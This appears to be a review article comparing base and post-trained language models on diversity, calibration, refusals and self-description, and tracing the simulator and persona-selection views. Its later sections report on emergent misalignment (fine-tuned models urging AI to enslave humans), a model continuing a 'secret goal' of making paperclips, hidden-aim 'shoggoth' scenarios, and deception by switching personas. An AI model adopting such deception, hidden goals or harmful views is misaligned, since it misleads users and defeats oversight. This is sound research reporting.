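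Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), models can be either less or more varied than the texts they should resemble, and fine-tuning can correct both problems. The same paper cites evidence that, even among equally correct replies, raters tend to prefer those to which a base model assigns higher probability. If so, preference training would favour typical replies even if the reward model measured raters' preferences perfectly.

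For reinforcement learning, the argument is mostly theoretical. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the usual goal of maximising the average reward. In the simplest version of this training, the score z_i of answer i changes in proportion to

p_i × (r_i − r̄)

where p_i is the answer's probability, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward. Suppose two correct answers both earn a reward of 1, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and wrong answers earn 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the scores rise in proportion to 0.18 and 0.03. The more common answer gains six times as much, although the two are equally good. A penalty for drifting from the starting model opposes this pressure without removing it, so the strength of the penalty matters. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used no such penalty, and the models trained only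 by that method still kept most of their variety, so the pressure can be weak in practice. The narrower programs of the model that trained longer on code are what one would expect if it builds up with training.

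## Comparing self-descriptions, calibration and imitation of people

A chat model differs from its base model in how varied its output is and how it describes itself. It also refuses more requests, gives less reliable probabilities and is usually worse at imitating people. These comparisons can mislead because the two models usually get different prompts.

A fairer test has three conditions: the base model on plain text, the chat model on the same plain text, and the chat model in its chat template. The difference between the first two comes from training, and the difference between the last two comes from the template. Researchers still need to check whether the base model was trained on assistant text and whether one model is more capable, since either could also explain the results.

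### When a model starts to call itself an AI

Šekrst used all three conditions to find out where chatbots' statements about themselves come from. The study ran the same 40 test items on 34 checkpoints of a small Pythia model, 32 checkpoints of the smallest OLMo 2 base model, and the three post-trained versions of that OLMo model.

The largest group of items presented ten statements about inner life in five ways: as a plain question, in a story about a chatbot, as a quotation whose source the model had to identify, as a report of what a model was asked, and after a sentence saying that the model has no inner life. With 25 continuations of each combination, every checkpoint produced 1,250 texts. A program then counted the texts in which an AI spoke in the first person and those that asserted or denied consciousness. The results for OLMo 2 were:

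| | Base | After demonstrations | After preference training | Released chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks as an AI, all five settings | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Asserts, plain question | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Denies, plain question | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Denies, after being told it has no inner life | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Speaking as an AI therefore appears with the demonstrations, and preference training halves the claims to be conscious. The base model's answers to the plain question are hardly self-descriptions, since fewer than 1% came from a speaker who claimed to be an AI.

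Lower capability doesn't explain the base model's low rate well. If it did, the rate should have risen with training, but it reached its usual range by 147 billion tokens and was no higher after four trillion. The base model had also learned to write about AIs, since it mentioned them in the third person in 29% of its texts.

The released model's trained denial of consciousness depends on the text looking like an assistant's turn. Without the template, the model claimed to be conscious in 32.4% of its answers to the plain question, about as often as the base model.

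A model's self-description also depends on the wording of the prompt. Inside the template, the released model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but when told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 answers. Šekrst argues that neither the claims nor the denials are evidence about consciousness, because the training text explains them and nothing is known to connect them to an internal state. This argument doesn't rule out such a state. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Large commercial assistants get far more post-training and may be more consistent.

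### The Assistant direction in base models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token. Averaging the activations over each of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other gives a direction. Researchers can then steer the model by adding this direction to its activations as it writes, which makes the output more like one of the sets.

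Chat models answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and also as themselves. Subtracting the average over the roles from the average for a model's ordinary answers gave the Assistant direction. Steering chat models away from it made them more willing to take on other identities.

Lu and colleagues took the direction from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions to find out what it meant before post-training. The base models then continued openings that give no details about the speaker, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength, and another model sorted these into categories.

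When the models were steered towards the Assistant, more of the speakers were therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. More called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is built mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that associations such as being an AI come later.

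The prompt can't explain these changes, because the openings were the same with and without steering. Assistant text in the training data might explain them, since both models are newer than ChatGPT. However, chatbot transcripts would probably have produced speakers who call themselves AIs, and steering mainly shifted the speakers towards human helpers. Repeating the experiment on a model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would test this explanation better. Adding random directions of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to this direction.

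The researchers also ran the Gemma chat model's role-play answers through its base model, and found that the roles differed along almost the same main directions in both models. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both models processed the same answers, and any good predictor would represent the difference between a consultant's prose and a bard's.

### Refusals before post-training

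*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that base models refuse many harmful requests, although many researchers had assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training. The paper tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, along with a chat version of each, on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

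The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". They used greedy decoding, so sampling at temperature 1 could give a different refusal rate.

The prompt may account for part of the result. Each request appeared in a dialogue with someone labelled as an assistant, and assistants in ordinary text often decline to help with crimes. One reader of the post suggested that a base model would write a "henchman" with fewer scruples. Changing only the label would test this.

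A follow-up comment on the post shows how much the prompt can matter. Pythia 12B refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt had only plain labels, and all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant. In many of the latter refusals, however, the model only said that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Askell and colleagues' fourteen-conversation prompt had a similar effect.

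Training data is the other main explanation. The Qwen and Gemma models are newer than ChatGPT, and Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset made by rewriting harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant declines to help. A base model trained on it would refuse because its developers intended it to.

LLaMA 1 is a useful check because its web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Together with the Pythia result, this suggests that some tendency to refuse comes from ordinary text, and that much of the familiar wording of refusals comes from chatbot text and post-training.

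Kissane and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated refusals, as it does in chat models, so post-training seems to have strengthened a tendency the base models already had. Removing it from the LLaMA 1 base model did not have this effect. LLaMA 1 may have differed because it had seen no ChatGPT text, or because it was less capable and sometimes only repeated the request. Testing a stronger model trained on equally old data would help show which explanation is right.

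### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. On a test with four equally common answers, a model that always gives each option 25% is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

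ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

OpenAI made the effect of post-training on calibration well known by comparing GPT-4 before and after it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this comparison for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training worsens their calibration even when it improves accuracy. But earlier studies had tested chat models only inside their chat templates, so the template could have caused the worse calibration.

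Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two causes. They measured the ECE of six pairs of models on MMLU, using the probabilities of all four answer letters:

| Model | Base | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
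| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, training added 0.13 and the template another 0.03, so the format explains only about a sixth of the damage.

A change in capability doesn't explain it either. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compares seven pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, where post-training changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. ECE was 0.02 to 0.07 before post-training and 0.33 to 0.66 after. For example, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B went from 43.6% to 43.1%, while its ECE went from 0.06 to 0.45.

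Letter probabilities are of little use for measuring a model's confidence in longer answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

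In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, which is further evidence against the capability explanation.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the penalty used in pretraining. Suppose a model answers questions that have two possible answers. It gives the likelier answer a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training should make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed.

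Training a model only on rewards for correct answers, by contrast, pushes it towards giving one answer with full confidence. If one of two answers is right 60% of the time, always giving it earns an average reward of 0.6, while giving it 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time earns only 0.52. Benchmarks add to this pressure when they score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

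Results from one set of related models fit this explanation. Training on demonstrations uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, and a version of Mistral 7B trained this way was better calibrated than a version that then also went through DPO. The theory also predicts poor calibration when a model reasons before answering, because it can't predict where the reasoning will lead. Base models that wrote out their working on mathematics problems were underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was nearly always right, even when only a modest share of the samples gave it.

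The template also affects how confident a model says it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed chat models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to get a more realistic estimate.

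A base model may be well calibrated on its own continuations, but it is less reliable at judging a chat model's answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this with five Qwen3 models, and the base models' scores did worse than checking how often the post-trained model's repeated answers agreed.

### Base models as simulated people

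Researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents, participants in experiments and users of new software. Most of them ask a chat model to play a person. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that a base model is better suited to this because it learned from text by many different people and can infer from a conversation which kind of person is speaking.

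The study tested seven pairs of base and chat models on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and real users' chats with AI assistants. For Reddit, the base model's prompt contained the thread's title and the comments with usernames, and ended with the next commenter's username. The chat model got the same thread with instructions to simulate that user and write only the comment. Each model wrote eight continuations for each of 1,024 threads.

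The table gives each model's perplexity on the real comments and on the comments it generated. The last column is MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other. A score of 1 means there is no difference by this measure.

| Model | Real comments | Own comments | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Small 24B, chat | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 |
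| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 |

A model that predicted people perfectly would predict its own comments about as well as theirs. The Qwen chat and reasoning models predicted their own comments very well and real ones very badly. The base models came closer, but they predicted their own comments less well than real ones, perhaps because sampling sometimes picks very unlikely tokens. When imitating the users in WildChat, a collection of conversations with AI assistants, the Mistral base model scored 0.97 on MAUVE and its chat version scored 0.62.

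In a travel-planning task, the simulated user had a private list of wishes, and the other person opened by asking how they were. The real user and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the other person. The chat model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the task, chat models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with about one for base models and people.

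In conversations about booking restaurants and finding attractions, however, the Qwen2.5 chat models matched the human pattern of requests, answers and thanks slightly better than their base models. Base models also sometimes drifted off the subject. Kang and colleagues reduced this drift by having a base model write several candidates and a post-trained model choose one without changing it. This brought the sequence of requests and answers closer to the human pattern, and on Reddit it kept most of the base model's variety.

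The different prompts are a weakness of this study, since better instructions might have helped the chat models. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter design that gives both models the same opening to continue and also fixes the subject, model family and length. The training data may also have included the public threads, which could favour base models if post-training weakens a model's memory of that data. Testing on threads written after the models were trained would rule this out.

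Human writing also changes in style within a text, so comparisons with model output need to account for this. When Milička and colleagues split human texts in two, the second parts were noticeably less conversational than the first. They therefore compared each model's change in style with the change in the human texts.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) has stronger evidence because it did not need the models to write anything. It uses transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measures the probability that a model gave to each participant's actual response.

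Base models predicted people better in almost every comparison, and the result held across several prompt formats. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models also became better at predicting people.

Post-training changed which answers the models favoured, as well as reducing the variety of their answers. Binz and colleagues found that the chat model's most likely answer matched people's choices less often than the base model's did. Lost variety could make a model worse at imitating people, since their choices vary, but it wouldn't by itself cause that drop.

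Adding a participant's age, gender, nationality and other details to the prompt made almost no difference to either kind of model. Further training on human responses did help, even on new tasks, so the loss seems to come from what developers train models to do, not from post-training itself.

Predicting individual responses is also different from knowing facts about a population. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on how characteristics are distributed in real populations. All of them did poorly, but in every pair the chat model did at least as well as its base model. A chat model may therefore be better for estimating how common something is, even if a base model is better at writing as a member of the population.

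## How prompting practice led to the simulator and persona views

People who used GPT-3 heavily in 2020 and 2021 found it hard to say what the model knew or wanted. It could fail to answer a question with one prompt and succeed with another, and it could write both sides of an argument equally well. In September 2022, Janus offered a way to describe this in the essay *Simulators*. Its main claim is that a trained model and the characters in its text are different things, so anyone asking about knowledge or aims has to specify which one they mean. Later writers applied the idea to chat models by treating the Assistant as one such character.

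### The rule and the characters it produces

Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but are not among the people or objects in it. Similarly, a model determines how any text is likely to continue, whether the text contains a lawyer, a chess game or no characters. Janus calls the model a simulator and the things that develop in its text simulacra.

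The essay illustrates the difference with an exam. A failing grade reflects on the student, not on the laws of physics, since another student can pass under the same laws. A wrong answer from GPT-3 likewise shows only how one character did in one text. The comparison is loose, because a model's parameters store the facts an exam tests and the laws of physics do not. But it explains why new prompts kept revealing abilities that earlier tests had missed.

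Janus reports that the word "simulator" came naturally after hours of generating text with GPT-3, some of it hundreds of pages long, and that the arguments for it came later. Several common experiences with base models point towards the same idea:

| What users saw | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| One prompt led to different characters and endings on different runs, which a loom makes easy to see | A text leaves open who is speaking |
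| A change of wording turned a wrong answer into a right one | A test measures a prompt and a character as well as a model |
| Characters with opposite aims shared a scene and vanished when it ended | Aims belong to characters |
| Careless prompts got careless continuations | The model picks up traits of the likely author |
| A few sample conversations made a base model act as an assistant | The Assistant is a character too |

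The essay proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which builds on an older idea in AI alignment, the orthogonality thesis, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. Janus argues that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, if those agents are predictable. The simulated agents can be as incompetent as the text requires, but the model's own ability limits how capable they can be. For example, a strong predictor of chess games should be able to continue a beginner's game with a beginner's blunders.

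The thesis is about what a predictor can write, not how often it does so, and it does not imply that any particular character is safe. It also assumes that training produced a predictor rather than a system with some other aim that predicts well during training.

### Why agents, oracles and tools were a poor fit

Earlier writers on AI alignment had sorted advanced AI mainly into agents that pursue goals, oracles that give true answers, and tools that do a specific job. Janus argued that a base model can act like any of these but is none of them.

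In pretraining, GPT-3 learns to predict text that already exists. The training program never samples the model's output, so it can't reward a token for its effect on what comes later. An agent whose goal was to predict text well would have reasons to make its own text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off, but pretraining gives GPT-3 no such reasons. A character in the text may still scheme, but the model will just as readily continue a story in which the scheme fails.

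An oracle is supposed to give true answers, whereas pretraining rewards realistic text, including realistic mistakes. Testers who treated GPT-3 as an oracle also underestimated it, because they took its score with one prompt as the limit of its ability. Wang and colleagues' test of the "Okay" opening shows that a score with one prompt can understate the ability of current models too.

Calling a model a tool fits how people use it but not how it was trained, since nobody trained GPT-3 for a particular job. Even "imitator" can mislead if it suggests copying one person, because the training text has millions of authors and most prompts describe situations none of them wrote about.

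### Does "simulator" add anything to "predictor"?

Some critics say everything useful in the essay follows from "the model predicts the next token". Defenders reply that this phrase leaves out what the training text is like. Many people with different aims wrote that text, so the model's behaviour depends on which of them the context suggests. Janus later agreed that the essay mostly says obvious things, and saw its contribution as pointing them out and giving people words for them.

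"Next-token predictor" can also mislead. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase confuses levels of description, since people are also predictors at the level where they anticipate what they will sense next. Both "next-token predictor" and "simulator" describe what training rewards without specifying how the network does it.

A more serious complaint is that people read too much into the word "simulator". Some readers concluded that a network must contain a working copy of a human mind, that it could never do better than people, or that larger models would be safe because they would only be more faithful copies. Defenders answer that the simulation is the growing text, with each new token as one step. How the network computes a token's probabilities is a separate question.

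Critics object that this modest reading predicts almost nothing. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero also moves a game forward one step at a time, and nobody learns much by calling it a simulator. The best reply is that AlphaZero, given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, plays whatever move it rates highest, while a text predictor is trained to expect the move Carlsen would make. The modest reading therefore gives a usable rule for base models, which is to work out what most likely produced the text so far and expect what that source would write next. The same reasoning explains why document framing works.

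### Yudkowsky's objection

The rule fails when the source could do something the model can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, based a wider objection on this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He asks readers to imagine being in a box and trying to predict the next word of all the text on the internet.

The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The person who wrote it could choose the primes first and multiply them. A model predicting the list sees the product first and has to factor it, which is much harder when the numbers are large. Similarly, scientists only had to observe the results they report in a paper, but a model has to predict them. Someone may have spent an hour writing a verse, yet the model gets a single pass through its network for each token.

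Yudkowsky concludes that text prediction can reward abilities beyond human level, and that a system trained on such a different task probably won't think as people do. An actress can predict and perform your mistakes without being as error-prone as you are.

Readers who replied to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that human ability does not limit what GPTs can do, but they questioned other parts of the argument. One pointed out that the examples describe the training task, while the title makes a claim about the trained model. Others objected to the claim that the task is harder than being a human, because it compares perfect prediction with ordinary human performance, and people are not perfect at their own tasks either. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, in which training keeps rewarding improvement after the model reaches human level.

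That reading is compatible with *Simulators*, which also allows a model to be more capable than any character it writes. The remaining disagreement is about what happens inside the network, and neither essay presents direct evidence on that.

### Inferring an author and playing a role

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) turned part of the idea into a testable claim. Andreas argued that a model predicting text sometimes infers the likely author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these inferences affect what it writes.

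Andreas demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third another set, and the rest both. Each article listed ten statements its author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, and the articles it generated had nearly the same proportions: 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third.

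A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. This is about as good as possible if the two sets are equally large, do not overlap, and each statement is one token. An author who believes everything will write five statements from the same set one time in 16, which makes the author's type impossible to recognise. Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, and 89% of the articles it generated fitted that kind.

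The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs about this small world, but it could write as an author with consistent beliefs. Real authors are far more complicated, and the paper's examples of ordinary prose come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already post-trained. Andreas does review one result from real text. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive. Changing that unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

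Shanahan, Reynolds and McDonell applied the idea to dialogue. Reynolds and McDonell had earlier developed the multiverse idea while working with GPT-3. Their paper with Shanahan describes a dialogue system as playing a role, which lets people use words like "believes" and "wants" for the character without applying them to the model. Unlike an actor, who usually knows the part in advance, a base model starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation continues.

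The game of 20 questions shows the difference. A model asked to think of an object may not have chosen one. Suppose 1,000 objects are possible and each answer rules out half of them. After five answers, about 31 still fit. If the player then gives up, asks for the object, and regenerates the reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, whereas a person who had chosen one would always name the same object.

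Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating a model's answer several times to find out why it says something false. If the false answer changes from run to run, the model is making it up. If it stays the same, the model probably learned a mistake or has outdated information. If it varies with what the listener already knows, the character may be deceptive. This test should work best on base models, because a chat model with mode collapse can repeat the same made-up answer every time.

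They also argue that there is no hidden speaker behind the roles, so a chatbot that says it wants to survive is playing a character who wants to. They do not find this very reassuring, since a character with access to email or a bank account can do real harm. Their account is about base models, and they warn that reinforcement learning may blur the line between simulator and character.

### An unfinished character

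nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, asks where the Assistant's character came from. Its creators specified very little about it. Early prompts such as Askell and colleagues' fourteen conversations showed only a few traits, and a good predictor needs to know more than that about a speaker. According to nostalgebraist, models fill the gap with whatever else they have read, including science fiction about robots and, later, what people write about chatbots.

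This adds a practical consequence to the role-play account. If developers don't specify a trait, the model will take it from its training text, so they are writing a character whether they mean to or not. It also suggests that published warnings about dangerous AI could influence later models.

In a comment on the essay, a reader called evhub agreed with nearly everything but doubted that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect. *Alignment Pretraining*, which Marks and colleagues cite, has since provided some experimental evidence on this. It found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. But the experiment increased the amount of such text, so it doesn't show how much effect the ordinary amount has.

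### The persona selection model

Lambert traces the step from many characters to one Assistant to a review of *Simulators* that the blogger Scott Alexander published in January 2023. Alexander argued that if training punishes a simulator for bad characters, it will start simulating good ones, until it "only ever simulates one character". In February 2026, Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave the idea a name and a fuller statement. Their persona selection model makes two claims:

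1. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems.
2. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chat model behaves.

This leads to a rule for predicting the effects of training. If developers train a model to respond to input x with output y, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

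The rule can explain some odd results. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also started saying that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 1870s and most of the 1880s. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in that period. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on text saying that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin answering that way.

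Marks and colleagues also wrote the first words of the model's output, a technique familiar from base models. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". That goal comes from well-known stories about AI, and the model's post-training probably didn't reward it.

Some behaviour is harder to attribute to any character. Chat models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that 3 + 5 is not 8 immediately after confirming in its reasoning that it is. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying and failing to portray a competent assistant, just as an author can't give a character a fact the author doesn't know. This is plausible, but the theory becomes hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and strange behaviour is treated only as a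 failed performance. Experiments that change the training data are a better test.

### Insecure code, with and without a request

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

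The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also sometimes told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training. On a broader set of 48 questions, the trained GPT-4o's rate was 6%.

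Applying the persona rule means asking who would secretly put security flaws in a user's code. The table treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. It uses invented numbers, assuming that a careless programmer writes insecure code 40% of the time, a malicious one 90%, and a competent and honest assistant 5%.

| Character | Before training | After 1 example | After 3 | After 5 |
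|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 98% | 82% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 8% | 77% | 95% |

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a security class, all three characters would probably provide it. If each does so 90% of the time, the examples give no evidence about which one is speaking, and the probabilities stay as they were before training. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same code with such requests added, and broad misalignment did not appear. They concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its replies. Developers now use this method, called inoculation prompting, to limit the side effects of flawed training data.

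The calculation leaves out a possible character who is helpful in everything except code. Like the malicious character, this one would write insecure code 90% of the time, so no number of coding examples could change the odds between the two. If it started four times as likely as the malicious one, it would stay four times as likely, and about 20% of the answers to other questions would be malicious. But a different starting ratio would fit any other rate equally well. The persona account therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

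Betley and colleagues found that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. This fits poorly with the idea of a malicious character, which would have little reason to refuse. Models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

Emergent misalignment also appeared in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it doesn't depend on post-training. After training on code, this model answered every question with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a small web application. Some answers were hard to classify, such as a script that displays the words "join my cult". Qwen2.5 is also one of the less clean base models.

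### Testing for a persona inside the model

A rival explanation needs no inference about character. Training on insecure code changes many parameters, some of which also affect other behaviour, so broad misalignment could be a side effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two explanations using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model.

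Nadaf gave the model the same response once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after one of a cautious speaker. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. These differences were similar in four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, before the model had any harmful training.

Nadaf then trained the model on harmful data while removing this pattern from its activations. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the model without the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that an existing representation of the speaker is involved. However, removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so the improvement may be partly due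 to the training failing. Nadaf also started from a chat model, so the pattern may not come from pretraining.

The comparison between plain insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material came out differently here. Models trained on the plain code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%, which is the opposite of the order the persona rule predicts. A more sensitive measure, based on log-probabilities at the first training step, showed the predicted order, but the difference was small. The effect of a request may therefore depend on the model, and rates this low are a weak test.

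Other work raises further doubts. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a study in which inoculation prompting hid the misalignment from ordinary test questions, but prompts resembling the training data still revealed it. Misalignment has also appeared after reinforcement learning with rewards that contained nothing harmful, where it is less obvious what kind of character the training implied. *Knowingly Wrong* also mentions a proposal that models become broadly misaligned because training finds the broad change more easily than the narrow one. This is compatible with the persona account, which doesn't explain why one character is easier to reach than another.

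### Could the model have aims of its own?

Even if the Assistant is a character, the model that produces it might also have aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views and do not choose between them:

| View | Where aims come from | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the model runs without favouring any outcome | Yes, apart from errors in running them |
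| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Not always |
| Shoggoth | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own purposes | No |

The shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that AI researchers often draw wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues also consider human-like possibilities. Another persona could be playing the Assistant, or the model could be writing a story in which a helpful assistant is later corrupted. In that story, the Assistant would not be planning its own corruption, so studying its present character would not reveal the danger.

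On the router view, an assistant could deceive people without a deceptive character. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The user is misled either way, but a test for dishonesty in the character would find nothing in the second case.

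Marks and colleagues removed the chat format and gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats". The model continued the prompt as if it were part of a programming notebook file, much as a base model might. They take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth view, because the model shows no consistent aims outside its conversations. This evidence is weak, though, because a model with hidden aims would have no reason to reveal them there.

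Other results count against the strictest operating-system view, in which a chat model remains a pure predictor. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a recipe for anthrax outside any dialogue, it always changed the subject. Its coin-flip predictions were also biased. Neither result shows whether the Assistant's traits are carrying over into other text or the whole model has acquired preferences.

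### What came from practice and what from experiments

The central ideas came mostly from practice. By the end of 2022, users of base models had distinguished the model from the characters it plays and explained why one prompt is a poor test of ability. Anthropic had already prompted a base model to play a helpful AI assistant in 2021. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the persona selection model is original, and they credit Janus, Andreas, Shanahan and nostalgebraist, among others.

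Researchers could not tell from prompting whether anything inside a network corresponds to a character, or whether post-training keeps the characters that pretraining produced. The evidence comes from experiments, such as Andreas's encyclopedia, Nadaf's interventions, and Lu and colleagues' finding that the Assistant direction already exists in base models. Through experiments, researchers also found effects that the simulator view had not led people to expect, such as the biased coin flips.

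Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence for the persona account than the good fit suggests. Betley and colleagues found the effect unexpectedly and first reported it in February 2025, a year before the persona selection model appeared. It is easier to fit an explanation to a known result than to predict a new one. The rule would gain more support if researchers used it to predict the effects of new training data, including cases where the side-effect explanation predicts something different.

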